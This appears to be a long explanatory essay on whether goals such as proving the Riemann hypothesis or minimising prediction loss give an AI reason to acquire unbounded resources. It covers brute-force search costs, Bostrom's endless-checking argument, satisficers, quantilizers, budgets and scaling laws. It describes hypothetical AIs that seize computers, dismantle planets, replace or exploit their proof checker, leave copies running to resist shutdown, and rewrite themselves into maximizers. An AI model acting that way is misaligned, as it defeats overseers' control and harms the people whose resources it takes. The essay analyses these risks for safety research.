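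A finite check can complete a proof when a theorem covers every other case. The computer check of the numbers up to 5,040 helped Lagarias because Robin had already dealt with all the larger ones. A theorem can also cover infinitely many zeros at once. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, that all the zeros in question have real parts within 3/8 of ½, which no number of individual checks could have established.

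For an AI that wants a proof, checking more zeros is mainly useful for deciding whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. After the first few trillion, checking another trillion would hardly change that decision.

### True statements without a proof

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent system capable of basic arithmetic, there are statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove. An AI that searches such a system for a proof or disproof of one of these statements will search forever.

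The Riemann hypothesis could have been undecidable in ZFC, but only if it was true. If a claim about every whole number is false, some number violates it, and the arithmetic for that number is a disproof in ZFC. So if the hypothesis had been undecidable, there would have been no counterexample. The machine with 120 states would have run forever, and there would have been no proof of this in ZFC.

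Yedidia and Aaronson constructed a machine that really is in this position. The simplest design lists every consequence of ZFC and halts if it reaches a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by another of Gödel's theorems, it cannot prove its own consistency. To use fewer states, they based their machine on a statement about graphs due to Harvey Friedman, which brought it to 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki, by the end of September 2026 a programmer working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reported a machine with 256 states, so undecidable questions can be short and simple.

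An AI in this position could not always find out that its search was hopeless. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so proving that even one statement has no proof in ZFC would also prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that accepted only arguments from ZFC could never establish that a proof it was looking for did not exist.

When a statement can't be proved from the existing axioms, people usually add more. With the extra axiom that ZFC is consistent, for example, they can immediately prove that the machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC runs forever. But an AI free to choose any axioms could adopt the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove it in one line. The person who sets the task has to specify which axioms are allowed, and whether the task has an end depends on that choice.

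On his web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that he checked the Lean files and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### The cost of trying everything

Even when a proof exists, the program that tests every string is nearly useless. A computer stores text as bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^n strings of n bits, and every extra bit doubles the work. In a year, a computer that tested a billion billion strings a second would get through all the strings of up to 83 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text.

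Ten such computers would add about 3.3 bits to the length of proof that a search can reach in a given time, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That is less than half a character. A billion of them would add about 30 bits, or not quite four characters. In general, multiplying the hardware by k adds only the base-2 logarithm of k, in bits, even if the computers fill the solar system.

The shortest version of the 2026 proof so far has about 76,000 lines and also draws on Mathlib, Lean's large library of existing mathematics. Even if each line were a single character, a brute-force search would have about 10^183,000 strings of that length to check. If brute force were the only way to find proofs, the AI in the thought experiment would have practically no chance of success even after dismantling the planets, though it would dismantle them anyway if it lost nothing by doing so.

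Even a search that tries only valid moves grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If a proof has 100 steps and the rules permit ten moves at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of valid moves, and ten times the hardware lets the search reach proofs that are one step longer.

### Ideas in place of hardware

Mathematicians and modern AI systems have some sense of which moves are promising, so they don't work through all the permitted ones. This sense can help more than any quantity of hardware. In the example with 100 steps, suppose only one sequence works and a guide picks the right move half the time. An attempt then succeeds with probability 1 in 2^100, so the search takes about 10^30 attempts on average. If the guide picks the right move 90% of the time, the average falls to about 38,000. Getting the same improvement from hardware would take more than 10^25 times as many computers.

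Breaking the proof into parts helps just as much. Suppose someone divides the 100 steps into ten lemmas, or intermediate results, of ten steps each, and the proof assistant can check each lemma separately. The guide that is right half the time then needs about 1,024 attempts per lemma, or about 10,000 short attempts for the whole proof, instead of 10^30 long ones. A failure in one lemma no longer wastes the work on the others. The hard part is then finding the right lemmas, which may be most of the work for a famous open problem.

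A theorem can also greatly shorten the search for a counterexample. The usual quick formula for the sum of a number's divisors, which *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) includes, requires the number's prime factors, and these are hard to find when the number is large. But Robin proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is false, his inequality must fail for at least one "colossally abundant" number, a rare kind of number with an exceptionally large divisor sum for its size. Lagarias noted that the same is true of his own inequality. A program can build these numbers directly from their prime factors and ignore all the others. Only 22 of them are below 10^18, so 22 tests replace a billion billion. There are still infinitely many colossally abundant numbers, so testing them all would never end.

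Research on busy beavers now combines brute force with guided proof. Researchers can settle some machines by running them until they halt, but they need a proof to show that a machine never halts. In September 2026, one researcher extended the calculation for an unresolved six-state machine from about 17 million terms to 100 million, looking for a power of two, but found none, so whether the machine halts remained unsettled. The number of unresolved six-state machines fell from 964 to 797 that month, which BusyBeaverWiki attributed largely to the growing use of AI solvers. In November, according to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor used the proof assistant Rocq to confirm proofs for 22 machines, from a neighboring category, that others had solved with AI.

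Guidance also needs computing, both to train an AI system to recognize promising moves and to run it during the search. The figure of 3.3 bits therefore underestimates what more hardware could contribute to a guided search. If ten times the hardware improved the guide in the 100-step example from 50% to 60% accuracy per step, it would reduce the average number of attempts by a factor of about 80 million. Only experiments can show how much extra computing would improve accuracy. The benefit ends once the guide always picks the right move, because the search then needs only one attempt.

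### Which requests have an end

"Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is a capped goal if the hypothesis follows from the allowed axioms. Otherwise the search never ends. "Decide the Riemann hypothesis" is a safer request for someone who doesn't know the answer, because the search also ends if the hypothesis is false. It would run forever only if the hypothesis were true but unprovable from those axioms. The 2026 proof showed that both searches have an end for this hypothesis, but there is no such assurance for an open problem.

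A limit on proof length makes either request finite. An AI looking for a proof of at most a million characters has only finitely many strings to test, and if none of them works, it can report that no such proof exists. But there are so many strings that the limit offers no practical protection. An AI that tried to test them all could use up every computer in the solar system long before it finished.

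"Find the shortest proof" is technically capped once any proof exists, because only finitely many strings are shorter than a proof of n bits, and an AI could test them all. In practice there is nearly always more to do. Five days after the release of the original proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published the version of about 76,000 lines, which cut the length by more than 99% by rewriting the argument. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reported that volunteers had earlier tried to shrink the original by automatically deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but they could remove about 8% at most, and their reduced version never compiled.

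Nobody knows how much more such rewriting could shorten the proof. To be certain that a proof of this size was the shortest, an AI would have to rule out an astronomical number of shorter strings, either one by one or with an argument that excluded them all, and a manageable argument of that kind may not exist. Asking for the shortest proof therefore turns a task that people have already completed into one that could use any amount of hardware.

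## Why a finished answer may not end the work

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI might keep working even after it has found its proof, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. His main example is a factory AI with the goal of making at least one million paperclips. After making them, the AI still assigns a tiny probability to having fallen short, since its senses or memory could be wrong. Another paperclip lowers that probability slightly, and the AI loses nothing by making one, so it keeps going.

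Changing the number doesn't solve the problem. An AI that wants exactly one million paperclips would stop making them, but it could count them again, inspect each one for defects, and build more and more computronium to look for some obscure way it might have failed. Bostrom drew the same conclusion for a target between 999,000 and 1,001,000, and *Superintelligence 12* makes the same argument with ten paperclips. An AI that wants a single proof could likewise keep rereading it forever.

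### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the AI's estimate of its chance of success stays below 1 forever. Statisticians use Cromwell's rule, which is to never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no later evidence could then change it. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI safety problems, applies the rule to the enchanted broom in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. In this version, the broom scores 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The cauldron soon looks full, but the broom's cameras might be faulty. Another bucket of water always raises the expected score a little, so the broom keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

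The Riemann hypothesis is a matter of logic, but whether a certain file contains a proof of it, and whether a computer read the file correctly, are facts about the physical world and can still be doubted.

A real program might break this assumption by accident. Computers usually store a probability as a 64-bit number with about 16 significant digits. If the chance of failure falls to 10^-17, the computer rounds the chance of success to exactly 1, and a program that compares only chances of success would calculate no benefit from another check. This rounding is not a reliable safeguard, because a program that stored the chance of failure instead could represent values below 10^-300.

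The AI must also lose nothing it values by checking, the same condition that made an unsuccessful search endless. And it must be able to repair the errors it finds, because a check is useful only if the result can change what the AI does. An AI that finds a gap in its proof can usually try to fill it. But if the task was to deliver a proof by noon, finding the gap at 12:01 is too late to help.

A deadline therefore removes most of the reason to keep checking afterward, though the broom could still flood the workshop before 1 p.m. But an AI that doubts its cameras can also doubt its clock. If there is a tiny chance that the deadline hasn't passed, and the AI loses nothing by checking, it will continue.

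### How many checks are worth making

Suppose an AI has a proof and puts the chance that something is wrong with it at 1 in 1,000. Success is worth 1. Each check finds nine tenths of the errors that might remain, and the AI can repair whatever it finds. The first check then has a 0.0009 chance of rescuing the project, so it is worth 0.0009. If it finds nothing, the doubt falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the second check is worth 0.00009. In general, check number k is worth

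0.9 × 10^-(k+2).

If each check carries a penalty of one billionth, the AI makes six checks and stops. The sixth is worth nine billionths, but the seventh would be worth only 0.9 billionths, less than the penalty. With a penalty of 10^-100 the AI stops after 97 checks, and with no penalty it never stops.

All the checks after the sixth, however many the AI makes, can together add no more than one billionth of the proof's value. The argument therefore depends heavily on the AI losing nothing by making them. If the AI valued the Earth at even a billionth of the proof, it would not dismantle the planet for a seventh check.

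Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with many goals would be no safer. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that a single goal the AI is never certain of having achieved is enough to make it want all the remaining resources of the universe. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and build defenses to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. This holds as long as taking the resources doesn't harm any of the AI's other goals. An AI that wants a proof, a red car and a million paperclips has more things to check and still no reason to spare anyone. But if it also had even a weak goal that conflicted with taking the resources, it would stop checking once its doubt was small enough.

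Endless checking also doesn't require endless resources. An AI could recheck the same proof on a laptop until the laptop broke. It would need a bigger computer only if that computer could remove doubts that the laptop couldn't, or if the AI expected someone to switch the laptop off.

When an AI does have such a reason, success can make it more reckless. Before it has a proof, a gamble that might destroy it could cost it the whole value of the proof. Afterward the proof exists even if the AI is destroyed, so the AI risks only its chance to reduce the remaining doubt. Suppose this doubt is one in a billion and quiet checking would remove half of it. Seizing the world's computers would remove nine tenths of it, but with a 30% chance that people destroy the AI before it can use them. On average the seizure removes 63% of the doubt, so the AI prefers it. An AI that wanted to keep a million paperclips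 in existence would refuse the same gamble if its opponents would destroy the paperclips too, because it would be risking all of them for a gain of less than a billionth.

Real systems may not reason this way. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of open-ended goals, Jemal Young objected that the idea of an AI becoming a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far", and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". The objection counts against applying Bostrom's argument to those models, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about an agent that compares stopping with every alternative and always takes the option with the highest expected value.

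### Doubt about a computer-checked proof

An AI still has reasons to doubt its answer after a proof assistant accepts the proof. A memory error could have made the computer report the wrong result, or a bug in the proof assistant could have made it accept a false step. The formal statement might also differ from the theorem the person had in mind.

Hardware faults are the easiest of these to rule out. Suppose a random fault makes a computer accept a bad proof once in a million runs. If a second computer checks the same proof, the chance that random faults make both accept it is one in a trillion.

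Running the same program again won't catch a bug, because the program will repeat its mistake. The remedy is a second checker written by other people. Lean makes this practical because a small core program, the kernel, does the final check of every proof, and programmers have written alternative kernels that can check the same proofs. Suppose each kernel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a bug that would make it wrongly accept this particular proof. If the bugs are independent, the chance that two kernels would both wrongly accept it is one in a million, and for three kernels it is one in a billion.

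Real bugs are unlikely to be fully independent, since the programmers work from the same description of Lean's logic and may misread the same difficult passage. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that every kernel shares a flaw, a second kernel reduces the doubt from about 1,000 in a million to about 11 in a million, but adding more kernels can't reduce it below about 10 in a million. So the steady tenfold improvement in the earlier example holds only while the AI can think of new kinds of check.

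A proof checker can't detect a wrongly formalized statement, because it only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. People have to compare the formal definitions with the usual ones, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the 2026 proof. They can also derive known consequences from the formal statement. Lagarias's inequality is a good choice for the Riemann hypothesis because it involves only divisors, fractions and logarithms, which are much harder to misstate than the zeta function. If someone accidentally formalized a weaker claim about the zeros, the derivation should fail.

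Even after all these checks, the axioms themselves might contradict each other, and by Gödel's theorem the AI could never rule this out using those axioms alone. If its goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, it has reason to look for a contradiction, since one would make the proof worthless as evidence. It has no such reason if the goal is only a proof from the stated axioms, because the proof would count either way.

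Checking the proof on two computers with a few proof-checking kernels and reading the statement carefully is enough for a person with other things to do. An AI that loses nothing by checking would continue, but most of the remaining doubt would be about flaws that the checks share. Running the same kernels on a solar system of computers would not address those flaws. The extra hardware would help only if the AI could use it to invent better checks, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by computronium built to clarify the AI's thinking.

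### Letting the checker decide

The person setting the task could define success as the checker's approval. The AI would then have no reason to worry about bugs in the checker or to prefer a real proof, because a mistaken approval would count as much as a correct one. If it exploited a bug in the checker's kernel, or replaced the checker with a program that accepts everything, it would achieve its goal without doing any mathematics.

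Bostrom described the general form of this problem as wireheading, in which an AI rewarded by a signal takes control of the signal and sets it to the maximum. He argued that such an AI would expand rather than lose interest in the world, because another backup system could always help protect the signal and keep it going. But this argument applies to a reward that accumulates over time. If the goal is a single approval, the AI has no future reward to defend, though it could still be uncertain whether the approval happened.

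A simpler way to end the work is to have something other than the AI decide when to stop. The brute-force program that tries every string stops when the proof assistant accepts one. It never estimates its chance of success, so residual doubt doesn't keep it running. Bostrom allowed for such exceptions by excluding AIs with a motivation system "of a special kind" from his claim. Builders could put a much more capable AI inside the same kind of loop. The checker would run on a separate machine to which the AI could only send files, and an ordinary program would end the run at the first approval.

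The AI's goal still affects whether it resists the end of the run in this arrangement. An AI that wants the theorem proved beyond doubt would see the end of the run as an interruption and might try to prevent it, for example by leaving a copy of itself running elsewhere. An AI that wants only one approval has much less reason to resist, since the run ends when it gets what it wants. But neither goal limits what the AI does before the approval, while it is still searching for a proof or trying to break into the checker's machine.

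Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's desire for approval. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can easily grant the score, which removes a motive for cheating or seizing control. But an AI that already has its approval may not try hard to find a proof. Redwood Research acknowledges this risk, and also that the method would not keep people safe from AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

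### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. Bostrom's range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips makes the goal satisficing, but the AI still maximizes its probability of reaching the range. A more promising approach is to change how the AI chooses, for example by having it accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success and then stop looking for a better one.

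Under this rule, residual doubt no longer gives the AI a reason to continue. Reducing the doubt from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 makes no difference, because the AI's confidence was already above 95%. Arbital's entry on tasks concludes that a broom with this rule seems to have a bounded job, because ever more laborious plans would not satisfy the rule better and better.

But the rule also permits the laborious plans. A plan that floods the whole workshop has a better than 95% chance of filling the cauldron, and so does one that fills the cauldron and then destroys the world. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point about an AI asked to paint one car pink. Bostrom notes that the first plan the AI considers might be to do whatever maximizes the probability of success. Since that plan passes the 95% test, the AI would look no further.

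How serious this is depends on how the AI comes up with plans. If it thinks of sensible plans first, it is usually safe, and the rule does not push it toward extreme ones. Danaher, in his summary for the IEET, was unsure what to make of Bostrom's reply and thought it hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before people can ignore it. The reply does at least show that the threshold cannot guarantee safety unless the builders also know how the AI comes up with its plans.

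In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer. A commenter on the post gave an example. An AI with a target of nine expected paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers nine, and will offer ten if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the ten and can expect nine, so the satisficer has to become a maximizer before the toss to meet its target.

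Other commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to rewrite itself. They are right that Armstrong's title goes too far, since a satisficer may be indifferent to the change. The game show example works only if the AI cannot reach its target by its usual way of choosing. Indifference is still a problem, because nothing stops the AI from rewriting itself if that happens to be convenient.

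The wording of the threshold also matters, because a plan that will almost certainly produce nothing can still meet a target for expected value. For example, a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, which averages ten, meets a target of nine expected paperclips. This problem doesn't arise with a proof, which is worth either 1 or 0, so an expected value of 0.95 always means a 95% chance of success.

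A threshold can also be out of reach, and exploration then doesn't settle. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows this for a simple learning program that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. To value an option, the program subtracts a satisfaction level from the option's average reward, then multiplies the result by the option's share of past trials. Suppose two options pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average. If the level is 0.55, the first option has a positive value that grows as the program uses it, so the program settles on it. If the level is 0.9, both values are negative and using an option more lowers its value, so the program keeps switching between them.

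An AI told to become 95% sure of the answer to an open problem could be in the same position. If no proof exists, it may never reach 95%, and a rule to stop at 95% would not make it give up.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design that specifies where the plans come from. *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement, gives the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with ordinary plans, such as those competent mathematicians might propose, and the probability that someone would propose each one. The AI ranks the plans by expected success, keeps the best 1%, say, and picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

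Discarding 99% of the collection makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before. If one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous, the quantilizer chooses a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000. In general, a quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q multiplies the probability of any plan, and so the expected harm, by at most 1/q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A maximizer might search the heap for the rotten one if rot improved its score.

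A quantilizer improves on the 95% threshold, which relies on the AI not thinking of an extreme plan. It is also unlikely to turn itself into a maximizer if ordinary mathematicians would hardly ever propose doing so. It handles remaining doubt about a proof well for the same reason. After a proof has passed the checker, mathematicians might run a second checker or ask a colleague to read the definitions, but they practically never suggest converting a planet into computers.

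The limit on a quantilizer's harm also limits its success. Suppose only one in a trillion of the plans that mathematicians would propose leads to a proof of a famous conjecture. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1% of plans has at most a one in ten billion chance of finding a proof. To have a good chance, it would have to keep only about a trillionth of the plans, and the guarantee would then allow a trillionfold increase in harm. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do fairly well, unlike proving the Riemann hypothesis.

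Small risks also accumulate. An AI that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster at each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Someone also has to supply the collection of safe plans. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from, and the question is harder to answer for research nobody has done before.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that limiting how strongly an AI optimizes adds too little safety for the capability it sacrifices, because it weakens good and bad planning alike. The paper is more favorable to training that ignores results beyond a short period. Training that never rewards an AI for anything that happens after today does not encourage it to spend years building hardware. The AI could still produce a long proof if people approved each day's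 work as a sensible step, but they would have to be able to tell which steps were sensible.

### A budget written into the task

Commenters in the reading group that produced *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting the energy an AI may use, the number of computing cycles it may run, or the region of space it may touch. Suppose an AI is asked to find a proof using at most 1,000 megawatt-hours, and exceeding that limit counts as failure. An AI that is unsure how much energy it has used then has a reason to stop early and leave a margin, because another check could put it over the limit. Checking its meter's accuracy would also use some of the allowance.

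The budget has to count all the work the AI causes, wherever it is done. If it covers only the AI's own data center, the AI could write a small program that spreads to other people's computers and does the work there. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. The person would still be doing little work even if the servant did an enormous amount. Arbital's entry on mild optimization proposes counting the effort of any helpers an AI builds as the AI's own.

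It is difficult to measure how much computation an AI is responsible for. If the AI publishes a useful lemma and a thousand mathematicians run their computers for a month to follow it up, a rule that sets a computing budget has to specify whether their electricity counts. Every useful publication would be a violation if all of it counted, but the AI could persuade people to exceed the budget on its behalf if none did.

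Asking the AI to use as little energy as possible would be worse than setting a fixed limit, because energy use can nearly always fall a little further. The AI would then have a new open-ended goal. Arbital raises a similar concern about AIs that try to reduce their side effects to zero, and recommends that an AI stop reducing them once they are small enough.

People can also enforce a budget from outside by cutting the power when the AI reaches the limit. This works whatever the AI wants, provided that it cannot get power elsewhere. But an AI that cares only about the proof has a reason to look for another supply. Including the budget in its goal removes that reason, so the two measures are stronger together.

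*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats budgets and decisions to stop as part of the basic description of an agent. It suggests judging an agent's decisions by the information, time and resources the agent had when it made them. By that standard, an AI that stops after six checks has behaved correctly even if someone later finds a mistake in the proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could make an AI keep to such a standard. They predict that penalties for excessive effort would produce only a surface habit, which would disappear as the AI became more capable and began to modify itself. They predict this mainly because they think trying as hard as possible is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to work than trying just hard enough. They also expect companies to avoid such training because persistent agents are more profitable. This second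 argument doesn't depend on their view of minds, since a customer with an unsolved problem will usually pay more for an AI that doesn't give up.

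## Prediction and other goals that can always be improved

A proof assistant either accepts or rejects a proof, but forecasts vary in accuracy and can nearly always be improved. Companies train language models to predict the next piece of a text, so measurements from this training show how much extra computation improves prediction.

### How to score a prediction

The usual score is log loss. The predictor assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In an example from Sebastian Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), a model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens, the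 short units a language model divides text into. Researchers also call this average "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

No predictor can have an expected loss of zero on truly random events. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. A predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance has an expected loss of 0.693. Giving heads a 60% chance lowers the expected loss to 0.632, and giving it 70% lowers it to 0.611, the lowest possible. Giving it 99% raises the expected loss to 1.389, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

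In general, if the outcomes have true probabilities p and the predictor states probabilities q, its expected loss is

Σ p × log(1/q) = Σ p × log(1/p) + Σ p × log(p/q),

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The sum containing log(1/p) is the entropy of the data, the true randomness that no predictor can remove. The sum containing log(p/q) is the reducible loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor states the true probabilities. The coin has an entropy of 0.611, so a predictor that says 50% has a reducible loss of 0.082.

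How much randomness remains depends on what the predictor can observe. A camera that recorded the coin's spin might allow a better forecast than 70%. Some data look random but aren't. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that the internet probably contains lists of large numbers followed by their prime factors. Whoever wrote such a list could start with the factors and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Predicting a text can therefore take far more computation than writing it.

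### What ten times the computing buys

Researchers have found that the loss of a well-designed language model follows a simple curve, known as a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^−a.

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is the entropy of the text, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The reducible loss is A × C^−a.

Suppose a is 0.05. Ten times as much computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so it removes about 11%. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much computation, and removing 99% of it takes 10^40 times as much. More computation always reduces the loss further, but the total of all future gains cannot exceed the present reducible loss.

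Such slow progress makes a predictor much harder to satisfy than the proof search in the data center example. Suppose the predictor has already used one day of computing, and count the removal of all its remaining reducible loss as worth 1. Each day costs 0.001, as before. A total of C days then has a net value of

1 − C^−0.05 − 0.001 × C,

which is highest at about 42 days, when the predictor has removed 17% of the loss. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the best budget rises to about 30,000 days, whereas the budget for the search only doubled, to 13.8 days. At a cost of 10^−100 per day, the search needed about 230 days. The predictor would buy about 10^94.

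A slight concern for people also gives less protection when the AI's goal is prediction. If an AI seeking a proof valued an intact Earth at a billionth of a proof, it would spare the planet after searching for 21 days, because so little doubt would remain. A predictor could still remove 75% of its remaining loss with a trillion times more computing. If it valued the Earth only as much as removing a billionth of that loss, it would dismantle the planet for hardware.

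The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured the loss of models of many sizes. They fitted a curve without the constant E, so their exponent describes the fall in the whole loss rather than in the reducible part. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included the constant and found

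loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With the best division between model size and text, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^−0.15. Ten times the computing then removes about 30% of it, and halving it takes about a hundred times the computing. This is much faster progress, but at a cost of 10^−100 per day the predictor would still buy about 10^86 days.

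The 2022 formula also shows why hardware alone is not enough. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the formula, its reducible loss was about 0.25, with 0.08 from its limited size and 0.16 from its limited training text. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have the 0.16 loss. Computers can generate more text to train on, but that text can't supply a record of events that nobody observed.

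Recent measurements still show slow progress. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the startup's training runs from 10^21 to 10^24 operations. This thousandfold increase in computation reduced the total loss by about a fifth on unseen code and by about a third on reasoning about unseen mathematics problems.

### The loss curves of 2026

AI companies used to keep their loss figures secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use the measure to set shared safety limits. The figures are for base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. OpenAI tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data.

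GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve one open mathematics problem after another. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 reduced perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, from about 2.5 to 2.1. This is equivalent to reducing the number of equally likely next tokens from 2.5 to 2.1. Evidently, a model can improve modestly at prediction while improving greatly at other tasks.

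The decline has also become much faster. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as four to ten times. The new rate can't last long. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, has a loss of 0.761, which would fall to zero in less than five years at this rate. That is impossible if the code contains any randomness. Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, so nobody can calculate how much of the 0.761 is reducible.

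Some observers doubt that the acceleration means much. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. He also mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but considered this unlikely. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power then took effect together.

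Anthropic's figures suggest that something similar happened there. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, and then from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. It therefore fell about 2.4 times as fast per month in 2026 as in the earlier period. Anthropic and OpenAI test on different data, so their losses can't be used to tell whose models are better.

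Log loss also does not measure all the benefits of computing. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A company would pay for these gains, but an AI whose only goal was to reduce log loss would pursue them only if they improved its predictions.

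### Better algorithms and the demand for hardware

Much of the recent progress came from better methods rather than larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish, now at Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the strongest ones may have used more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months. Better data also contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and texts of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer texts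 made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

An AI that only had to reach a certain loss would need a tenth of the hardware if its algorithms became ten times as efficient. An AI trying to minimize its loss would still benefit from more. If loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05, the same tenfold improvement reduces the benefit of one more computer by only 11%. The AI would buy about 10% fewer computers if they had a fixed price, but if it lost nothing by building them, it would still build as many as it could.

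Better algorithms can even make hardware more valuable. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses methods that help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An AI that used this method and moved from the smaller scale to the larger would perform 100,000 times as many operations but get the benefit of about 360,000 times as many.

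So far, companies have used more computing even as algorithms have improved. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. These companies also want revenue and new products, so their spending doesn't directly show what a pure predictor would do. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, generated training data and reinforcement learning all need it.

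### The best possible predictor

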